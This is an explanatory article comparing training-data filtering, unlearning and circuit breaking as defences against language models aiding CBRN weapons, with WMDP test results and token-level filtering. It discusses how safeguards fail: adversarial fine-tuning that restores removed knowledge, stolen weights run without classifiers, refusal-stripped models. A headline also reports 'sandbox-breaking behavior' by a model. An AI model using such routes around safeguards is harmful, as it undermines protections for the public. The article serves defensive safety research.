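# Filtering training data or removing knowledge afterwards: two defences against misuse of what language models know about CBRN weapons

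## Where a model's hazardous knowledge comes from, and how its removal is tested

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, some of which bears on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Much of that material is dual-use, meaning that the same science could help a vaccine maker or an attacker. Developers who do not want a model to help with such weapons can target the knowledge itself in two ways. Data filtering removes hazardous text before the model trains on it. Unlearning changes the model after training until the knowledge no longer shows. Comparing the two requires understanding how a model acquires hazardous knowledge and how to test whether that knowledge is gone.

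### How the knowledge gets in

A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts all the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token.

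A language model acquires knowledge as a by-product of learning to predict text. It can complete a sentence about the incubation period of measles more accurately if its weights somehow encode the answer, and training on hundreds of billions of tokens leaves a great deal of such knowledge in the weights. Removing it is hard because it isn't stored as a list of separate entries that an engineer could delete.

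In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards, on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of annealing, which many developers call midtraining. In this shorter stage, the developer resets the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and uses a selected mix with a larger share of instructive and specialised text than the open web. Annealing therefore gives technical subjects a second, more concentrated pass. If a developer filters only the pretraining data, the model can still learn hazardous material from the annealing data.

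Post-training covers everything after that. It turns a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, and it usually includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. It mostly changes which parts of its knowledge the model uses. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that later training rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which a little more training can remove. If that is right, a model that declines to discuss a pathogen may contain as much knowledge about it as one that answers. Unlearning methods also work on the finished model, and the main dispute about them is whether they change the underlying capabilities or only the wrapper.

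### Four points at which a developer can act

A developer can intervene earliest by filtering the training data. During training, the developer can leave the hazardous text in but control how the weights learn from it, for instance by steering its effects into a part of the network that can be removed later. After training, the developer can change the finished weights through refusal training, unlearning, or circuit breaking, which reroutes the model's internal response to harmful text without changing its response to harmless text. Once the model is deployed, a company that runs it on its own computers can place a deployment classifier, a separate model that checks requests and answers, between the model and the public.

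Large developers use several of these together. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the AI blogger thezvi reviews the safeguards Google DeepMind lists for its October 2026 model of that name: dataset filtering, monitoring during pretraining, several kinds of post-training, and layers of classifiers that run when the model is used. The details are vague because Google treats them as trade secrets.

Anthropic's newest release shows how much users' access to a model's knowledge can depend on the service alone. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so their knowledge is identical. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations in biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's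 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Why developers worry

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a scale of dangerous capabilities and now place their strongest models at or near a threshold for biological weapons.

Anthropic has two such thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. In the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes CB-1, and treats it as if it does. It places the model below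 CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic had also placed the earlier Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called that verdict much less clear than for previous models and added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In November, it placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but reasonably complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it.

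OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026, as High in biological and chemical capability, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). NTI's *Risky Business* explains that an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, received this rating because OpenAI saw a risk that it could meaningfully help novices create biological agents capable of severe harm. In July 2026, OpenAI gave the same rating to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest, as its *GPT-5.6* reports. The company has also begun to prepare for the next level, Critical, in biology, according to passages of the GPT-6.2 system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

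Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company says it cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon without mitigations is approaching the first such level for CBRN, specifically for biological information.

These statements differ in strength. OpenAI says that its models meet the threshold, whereas Anthropic and Google say only that they cannot rule it out, which is partly a claim about what their tests can show. The amount of harm that would follow is even more uncertain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's own estimates as highly uncertain because of a lack of historical and empirical data. None of these companies' conclusions concern radiological or nuclear weapons, although the term CBRN includes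 both.

### Three threats

How much it matters to remove the knowledge, as opposed to guarding it, depends on who is trying to get at it.

When someone uses a hosted model through an app or a programming interface, the developer keeps the weights, has every safeguard in force, and can monitor the account and close it. OpenAI's research, as NTI summarises it, suggests that making a successful weapon would require repeated questions over weeks or months, which gives a monitoring system many chances to detect misuse. Against this user, removing knowledge from the weights is a backup in case the user gets past both the model's refusals and the classifier.

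Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers that guard it. Anthropic counts security against weight theft among the protections that a CB-1 model requires. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework recommends a security level for each of its thresholds, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk. The public and restricted products in Anthropic's paired release use the same weights, so a thief would get the same file from either.

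Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues say the defining difficulty is that the developer has no control over what people do to the model afterwards. The developer also can't take back a release once copies are circulating. In 2025 they estimated that open models lagged closed ones by six to twelve months, so a capability that worries Anthropic or OpenAI today may be available for download fairly soon.

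Thieves and downloaders differ in number and in whether the developer meant them to have the file, but technically they are in the same position. Both can practise adversarial fine-tuning, which means training the model further to restore what a safeguard took away. The only protection left against them is whatever the developer did to the data, the training run or the weights. A removal method therefore has to be tested differently for them than for hosted users. For hosted users, it may be enough to ask the model questions and see whether it can answer. To test the method against thieves and downloaders, a tester also has to try to restore the knowledge and then ask again.

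### WMDP, MMLU and the score of a guesser

In either case, researchers need a set of questions, and they usually use WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge but harmless in itself. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, comes from subject-matter experts and covers six areas, including dual-use virology and research on viral vectors. One sample question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something any gene therapist would know. The test relies on the assumption that a model without this knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge that builds on it.

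A second test has to measure what else the model lost, since a model that had forgotten everything would also pass the first. Most researchers use MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects from law and history to physics. O'Brien and colleagues divide it into two parts. One covers the 53 subjects unrelated to biology, and the other covers high-school and college biology, which is harmless but close enough to the hazardous material that a filter might damage it. They leave out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. This choice is reasonable, but it means that neither part would detect a loss of legitimate virology knowledge, where one would most expect a loss.

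Both tests offer four answers to each question, so a model that picks at random gets 25% right on average. Successful removal should bring the score down to this chance level, not to zero. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, since a model can reliably avoid the right answer only if it still has some information about which answer is right. As a simplification, suppose a test-taker knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest. The expected score is then k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 50% corresponds to knowing one answer in three. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on the public WMDP-Bio, so losing all the knowledge it had would lower its score by only about 25 points. On a test of about 900 questions, pure guessing will usually score within three points of 25%.

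A test-taker can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the material. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer, without reading the question, scores 46%, nearly as high as their fully trained model. The formula above assumes that test-takers guess at random when they don't know the answer, so it would interpret that score as knowing 28% of the material. A model could therefore lose every relevant fact but still score far above chance by using such shortcuts, and anyone who took the raw score at face value would wrongly conclude that the removal had failed.

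The researchers built two repaired versions of the test. For the first, they showed three other language models the answer choices without the question and removed the questions those models could still get right, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they paired each question with each possible answer separately and measured the answer's perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p used in training, and it is higher when the model gives the words a lower probability. After a correction for length, the answer with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. The researchers removed questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. Chance is still 25%, but the test is harder because the model can no longer compare the options.

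The two versions of the test can rank the defences differently. Circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge slightly better than data filtering on the 868 multiple-choice questions, but data filtering did better on the 1,076 questions without visible choices. The multiple-choice version may also still allow shortcuts. When O'Brien and colleagues interfered with the internal signals of their filtered models, scores rose only on that version. They guess that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. That guess is some reason to prefer the version without visible choices when a study reports both.

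Refusals can also lower a model's score without any loss of knowledge, because a refused question earns no points. Anthropic ran into this with Mythos 5.1, so it took several of the model's scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version with the safeguards removed.

### Stand-ins

WMDP stands in for a test of real weapons knowledge, which nobody should publish because it would also show readers what to learn. Even the collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP is available only to people who register for it. Some experiments go further and remove a harmless subject, such as medicine, while trying to preserve related ones, such as the rest of biology. This lets researchers release their models, describe their attacks in full and use existing exams. The task is still similar to removing hazardous knowledge, because both require separating one body of knowledge from another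 that closely resembles it.

It is less clear whether the results carry over to knowledge of CBRN weapons. Medical text is all over the web, in news stories and forum posts as well as journals, whereas text that would actually help someone make a weapon is presumably rare and specialised. That might make it easier to remove completely, or it might make a few missed documents matter far more than they would in medicine, where one more article adds almost nothing. An experiment on medicine cannot show which is the case.

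### What knowledge tests leave out

Even if the stand-in is good and the test has no shortcuts, the test still measures recall of facts. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP-Bio does not directly evaluate biological-weapons capability. That capability may require working with images and using tools, and tools can also supply facts that the model's weights lack.

One omission is practical skill. Much of what makes an experiment succeed is tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. The Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure this knowledge. According to SecureBio, its co-developer, the test has 322 questions on fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge and emphasises working out why an experiment went wrong. Human experts average 22.1%. The 25% floor does not apply because a question can have several correct answers and the test-taker must find them all. Anthropic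 reports 58% for Mythos 5.1, so models do well here too, though this is still a written test.

Making a weapon takes many steps, most of which can fail, and a model that can supply every fact involved might still lose track of the steps over a long task. Anthropic therefore tests whether its models can plan complex virology work from beginning to end. It regards a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two tasks. Anthropic intends to drop one such test, on evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work biologically.

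The most important question is how much a model helps a real person. Uplift trials measure this directly by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Anthropic runs such trials but calls them high-effort, and may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. Expert ratings are easier to collect, but experts disagree. Of the chemists who tried Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and another gave it zero out of four for usefulness. The biologists' median rating was two, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time.

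Exercises with teams have also had mixed results. In the passages that thezvi quotes about one exercise for Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, but no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' statements are impressions that were not checked against a comparison group. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to run more of its evaluations with people and to work with third parties to develop new tests for CB-2.

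Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that it made scaling errors of an order of magnitude and gave figures for dose and yield that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic reports that users who knew enough to challenge the model usually caught these mistakes, while other users carried them forward. Removing facts from a model may therefore stop a novice but only slow an expert. A multiple-choice test can't measure this difference because it doesn't involve a user.

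## Removing hazardous documents before training

Filtering a corpus means deciding, for each document, whether to keep it. O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million web pages for pretraining and another 89 million documents for annealing. People can't read that much, and having a large language model read it all would be very expensive. The team therefore built a filter that checks every document crudely, then looks more closely at those the first check caught. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that instead ran one small classifier over the whole corpus.

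Both teams then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. O'Brien and colleagues reported scores near chance on WMDP's biology questions, while Anthropic reported a 33% reduction. Part of this large difference comes from the tests.

### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline starts with a list of terms. The WMDP project had collected 24,453 biology papers as examples of material to remove, including the papers behind the WMDP test's questions. O'Brien and colleagues gave about 15,000 of these to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and had it pick out scientific terms that are rare in ordinary writing. In a second pass, the model dropped terms unrelated to biological risk. Finally, the researchers compared the hazard-related papers with general biology papers and discarded terms that were too common in the general ones. This left 6,178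 terms, some as broad as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

A document is flagged only if it has two or more matches. The rest, 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the annealing documents, pass with no further check.

The second step is a small classifier, a fine-tuned copy of ModernBERT-Large, which estimates the probability that a document contains the unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. The expert-labelled ones were nearly all journal papers, but the same knowledge could appear on the web in a lecture or a news story. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and they added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier works through a long document in chunks, and one chunk above the threshold is enough to remove the whole document. The researchers set that threshold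 low, at an estimated probability of 1.05%.

They combined the two steps in several ways:

- The strong filter uses only the keyword list, so every document with two listed terms goes. It removes 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million web pages) and 9.36% of the annealing documents.
- The weak filter treats the pretraining data in the same way but adds the classifier for the annealing data, where it removes 4.96%. The researchers filled the gap with documents that the keyword list had caught and the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw about as much science.
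- An extra-weak filter uses both steps in both stages and raises the classifier's threshold to 0.5. It removes only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

The filtered corpora were smaller, so the researchers used some of the text twice to match the unfiltered model's 550 billion training tokens. All the models had the same 6.9-billion-weight architecture and training settings, so the researchers can attribute a difference in scores to the change in the data.

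### Two kinds of mistake

A filter can remove a harmless document (a false positive) or keep a hazardous one (a false negative). Precision is the share of removed documents that were hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removed. On held-out papers from the WMDP collection, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When O'Brien and colleagues added web pages labelled by Llama to the test, precision fell to 44% and recall stayed at 98%.

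The second recall figure does not measure what the keyword list misses, because the researchers took those web pages from documents the list had already caught. The first figure comes from journal papers much like the ones that supplied the keywords. How much hazardous material the list misses in forum posts or lecture notes is therefore unknown. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of their filters on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They infer from the low WMDP scores that recall was high enough.

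The false positives are easier to see. The weak filter removed, for example, a Wikipedia article about a 2020 college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. The researchers think that most of the removals from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites were mistakes. Translation exercises may account for other mistakes, because the classifier was trained only on English text.

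O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that discarding nearly a tenth of the data had so little effect on most general tests, and they came to see filtering too little as a more common worry than filtering too much. That view is plausible for subjects far from biology. Losing a basketball article, for example, does a model little harm because the web has plenty of others. The view is less reassuring for legitimate virologists, because many of the removed papers were ordinary biomedical research, such as a review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease. Removing whole documents also discards good text that appears in the same document as bad text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) traces this problem to earlier work on data cleaning.

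### Anthropic's six classifiers

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising hazardous text. Two relied on a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful CBRN content. For one, they fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples. For the other, they put the constitution in a prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, and asked it to flag violations.

Another two methods compare a document's perplexity under an ordinary model with its perplexity under a "canary" model specialised in CBRN material. The researchers made the canary either by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents or by placing such documents in its prompt. If the canary predicts a document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles that material. The two methods that needed the least computation were a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words,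 and a measure of how densely a document mentions names from a list of harmful items.

The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing the methods, so they generated some. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version without refusals answer questions from WMDP. They then calculated each classifier's F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. They left out the list of names because it was meant to catch only some kinds of harm. The prompted Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

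Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small model to scan it. They tried the small model alone, with the list of names as a parallel check, and with the prompted Sonnet as a second step. Adding the names brought no consistent benefit. Adding Sonnet made the filtering worse, and models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

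Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt conveys a subtle definition of harm less well than labelled examples do. The design of their test supports the first explanation. One model wrote every synthetic document as an answer to an exam question, and the hazardous and harmless documents came from different exams, so a classifier could do well by recognising the exam. Sonnet was also judging text that it, or a close variant of it, had written. A real corpus includes long reviews with two relevant paragraphs, garbled scans and textbook chapters on the border between the two categories. If Sonnet reviewed only the documents that the small model had flagged, as a second step usually does, each hazardous document it misjudged as harmless would also have gone back into the training data. The slight rise above the unfiltered score may be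 just noise.

A high F1 score can also mislead because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose that one web page in 1,000 is hazardous, and that a classifier catches 96% of the hazardous pages and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its precision is 96%. On a million web pages, it flags 960 hazardous pages and 39,960 harmless ones, so its precision is below 3%. The researchers also looked through samples of flagged text and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove. That is reassuring about false positives, but flagged text provides no evidence about the hazardous documents that the classifier missed.

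They chose the small fine-tuned model on its own.

### What a third of the score means

Because a guesser already gets 25%, Chen and colleagues report how much of the score above chance survives:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

The unfiltered model, described only as medium-sized, answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly, and the filtered model answered 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Assuming every answer is either known or guessed at random, the share of known answers fell from 11.6% to 7.7%.

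Each score has an error of ±0.4 points. The drop of 2.9 points is about five times the combined error, so filtering almost certainly had a real effect, but its size is less certain. If the two scores were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the loss could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The researchers also chose the threshold for this result, 0.939, after trying several, and choosing a good result from several tends to exaggerate the effect slightly. The filtered model clearly still knew some of the material, because its score remained far more than 0.4 points above chance.

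The same formula makes the results of O'Brien and colleagues comparable. The research group EleutherAI, which trained the models, lists their scores in *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The table shows the scores before any attack and the share of the above-chance score that each safeguard removed. The scores are from the two repaired versions of WMDP-Bio, one with visible answer options and one without. Two models received circuit breaking instead of filtering. One of them also received latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal signals to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

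| Safeguard | Documents removed (pretraining / annealing) | Multiple choice | Above-chance score lost | Options not visible | Above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 42.97% | – | 36.34% | – |
| Extra-weak filter | 0.94% / 2.02% | 38.02% | 28% | 29.37% | 61% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% / 4.96% | 33.99% | 50% | 26.77% | 84% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% / 9.36% | 35.37% | 42% | 24.44% | all |
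| Circuit breaking | 0 / 0 | 29.49% | 75% | 29.09% | 64% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 0 / 0 | 27.42% | 87% | 24.44% | all |

"Near chance" fairly describes the scores under the weak and strong filters when the options are not visible. With 1,076 questions, a guesser's score varies by a point or so in either direction by luck, so a score of 24.44% gives no sign of any knowledge. The phrase does not fairly describe the multiple-choice scores, where about half of the above-chance score remained after filtering. The weak filter does better than the strong one on one version of the test and worse on the other, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

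Before any further training, filtering was also no better than the best alternative, circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking scored exactly the same as the strong filter when the answer options were hidden and did much better on multiple choice. The case for filtering is that further training restores the knowledge far more easily after circuit breaking than after filtering.

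The filtered models may have kept so much of their multiple-choice score because they retained some of the knowledge, or because they learned to answer multiple-choice questions without it. The annealing data favour the second explanation, since they include more than 28 million examples from Flan, a collection of instruction exercises with many multiple-choice questions. During annealing, the unfiltered model gained almost five points on the multiple-choice version of the test and almost nothing on the other version. The strongly filtered model gained two points on the multiple-choice version and lost one on the other. If annealing had mainly taught these models biology, both scores should have risen. Circuit breaking may be a more effective defence on multiple-choice questions because it disrupts a model's whole response to biological text, including any test-taking strategies.

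O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models did badly only because the filter had removed their practice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained listed terms. Both gained about two points, so the gap stayed about the same. A lack of practice therefore doesn't explain the lower scores.

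### Why the two studies differ

Much of the gap comes from the type of test. Anthropic used ordinary multiple-choice questions, as does the full public WMDP-Bio. On WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues scored 52.79%, the strongly filtered one 39.91% and the weakly filtered one 41.16%, so the strong filter removed 46% of the above-chance score and the weak filter 42%. On roughly the same kind of test, then, Anthropic's filter removed about a third of the above-chance score and those of O'Brien and colleagues somewhat less than half. Anthropic's filter may also have removed more knowledge than the 33% implies, because no filter can remove the part of a score that comes from shortcuts.

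A filter's breadth also matters. Comparing the extra-weak and strong filters helps show how much, since the model size and test are the same. The extra-weak filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong one. It lowered the model's above-chance score on multiple choice by 28%, close to Anthropic's 33%. With the options hidden, the drop was 61%, compared with 100% for the strong filter. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also got a modest result with a narrow filter. Anthropic published its threshold but not the share of documents it removed, so outsiders can't tell how narrow its filter was.

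The filters also had different targets. O'Brien and colleagues took their keywords from a collection that includes the papers behind the exam questions, so their filter was aimed almost directly at the exam. Anthropic's classifier targeted harmful CBRN content. Because WMDP's questions are harmless in themselves, a filter that removed only dangerous text would leave many of the answers in the corpus. The published scores therefore can't show whether a modest fall on WMDP came with a small or a larger loss of truly hazardous knowledge.

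The models also differ. O'Brien and colleagues chose an annealing mix with extra science so that their unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio, which gave the filters more to remove. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. A reasonable guess is that the few answers such a model has learned are the most widely repeated ones, which would be the hardest to filter out. If so, Anthropic's result understates how well filtering can work.

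A third result, from OpenAI, is less encouraging. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company filtered its pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge and cut several biology datasets by about half (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology. It did about as well as its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

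This was not a controlled experiment, because the two models differed in more than their training data. It also tested a milder intervention than the other two studies did. After half the documents are removed, a fact that appeared in a hundred papers will still appear in about fifty. The result is decent evidence that removing half the documents on a subject doesn't work, but much weaker evidence about removing nearly all of them. Wallace and colleagues add that if the missing biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

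Filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents is unlikely to produce it. Being rude, or going along with a harmful request, requires no precise information. They examined two 1.7-billion-weight models from another team, one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples. If their explanation is right, CBRN knowledge should be among the better targets for filtering, although the evidence comes from small models.

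### Adding false documents

Adding false information to the training data might help more than only leaving out true information, because the model would have to unlearn the wrong answers before an attacker could teach it the right ones. Anthropic had already shown on a small scale that training on synthetic documents can change what a model treats as true, and O'Brien and colleagues tried the idea on their strongly filtered model.

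The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite WMDP's collection of hazard-related papers in two ways. The "weak" version changed names, numbers and technical terms but still looked plausible to a non-expert. The "strong" version kept each paper's subject but replaced its content with jumbled high-school cell biology. They then mixed one of the two versions into the annealing data.

Adding the false documents didn't work. The models were slightly slower to learn the real knowledge when the researchers later tried to teach it to them, but only on the multiple-choice questions. On the other measures, the documents brought no improvement over filtering alone, and they often raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it.

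The rise is surprising because false statements about biology should not teach a model true ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the model familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the test. The rewriting may also have left some true statements in place, particularly in the weak version, for which Claude had instructions to keep common knowledge intact. To explain why the model did not learn the falsehoods, the researchers point out that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so two papers on the same virus could contain different wrong answers, leaving no consistent false account to learn.

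## Removing single tokens, and what happens as models grow

O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers kept or discarded whole documents, so their filters could remove a short hazardous passage only by also discarding the harmless text around it. Leaving such passages in is risky because a model can learn from them. For example, OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from the phrase or two that appeared in some of its English training documents.

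In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried removing single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and found that documents mixing medical and other content were very common. Only about 23% of the educational web pages in their corpus had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but about half the tokens on those pages were not medical. More than a tenth of the tokens were medical on 37% of all pages, so at least 19% of all pages had that much medical content and still passed the document filter.

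### Two ways to drop a token

In ordinary pretraining, every token adds its −log p to the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Token filtering leaves the medical tokens out of the sum:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | the tokens before xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 if the token is medical and 1 if it is not.

In the milder variant, loss masking, this is the only change. The model still reads the medical words when it predicts the harmless words after them, so sentences stay intact, but it isn't trained to produce the medical words. It may still learn some of their meaning, because that helps it predict the rest of the sentence. The stricter variant, removal, prevents this by also replacing each medical token with a placeholder. The model then never sees the medical words, but the harmless text it learns from has many gaps.

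### Labelling the tokens

Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder for the labelling, because a list of words can't separate the medical and computing senses of a word like "virus". This tool from interpretability research breaks down a model's internal response to each token into thousands of features. Few are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable topic. Rathi and Radford took a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and had one Claude model describe each feature and another pick out the medical ones. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.

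A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four standard deviations or more above their average. The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified. This step is meant to catch a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", rather than only its last word.

Running a 9-billion-weight model over the entire corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers labelled a sample and trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of its tokens. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, so that it can use the context on both sides of a word. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the larger model that O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned for their filter.

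The document classifier that Rathi and Radford built for comparison scored higher, at 0.941, but it only had to decide whether a page as a whole was medical, so the higher score isn't evidence that it filters better.

### Tokens against documents

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. The forget domain, meaning the subject to remove, was medicine, including virology and immunology. The retain domain was everything else. Within it, the rest of biology was closest to medicine and so the easiest to damage. They chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

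To compare the two kinds of filter fairly, they varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset. Whenever a model trained on token-filtered data and one trained on document-filtered data were equally bad at predicting medical articles, the first was better at predicting biology articles.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reran both kinds of filter as baselines for their own method. They measured the models' loss on the correct answers to exam questions. The table shows how much each filter raised that loss compared with no filtering.

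| Model size | Document filter: medicine | Document filter: biology | Token removal: medicine | Token removal: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

Token removal did about twice as much damage as the document filter to both medicine and biology. At 521 million weights, the document filter did 3.4 units of damage to medicine for each unit to biology, and token removal did 3.6. The ratios at other sizes look similar. This does not refute Rathi and Radford, because Glarou and Jaggi tried only one filtering rate per method at each size. A document filter strict enough to match token removal on medicine might have done far more damage to biology. Still, these results show that token removal has a stronger effect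 much more clearly than they show that it offers a better trade-off.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted it into compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Suppose that a filtered model trained with compute C_f reaches a certain loss on medical text. The researchers plotted loss against compute for the unfiltered models and read off C_b, the compute with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The effective compute slowdown is then

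slowdown = C_f / C_b

At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the model did about as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the compute.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-weight model had the medical ability of an unfiltered model of about 330 million weights with document filtering, and of about 22 million with token removal. The smallest model in the series had 61 million weights, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending the curve below the sizes the researchers trained. The trained sizes alone would still support a large slowdown,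 of more than about 900 times.

The test also favours token filtering somewhat. Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from the medical test articles with the same method they used to label the classifier's training data, so they scored the models on the kind of token the filter was built to catch.

A slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. It doesn't measure how much medicine the filtered model knows. The unfiltered models' loss follows a power law, L = k·C^(−α), where k and α are constants. At equal compute, therefore,

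filtered loss / unfiltered loss = slowdown^α

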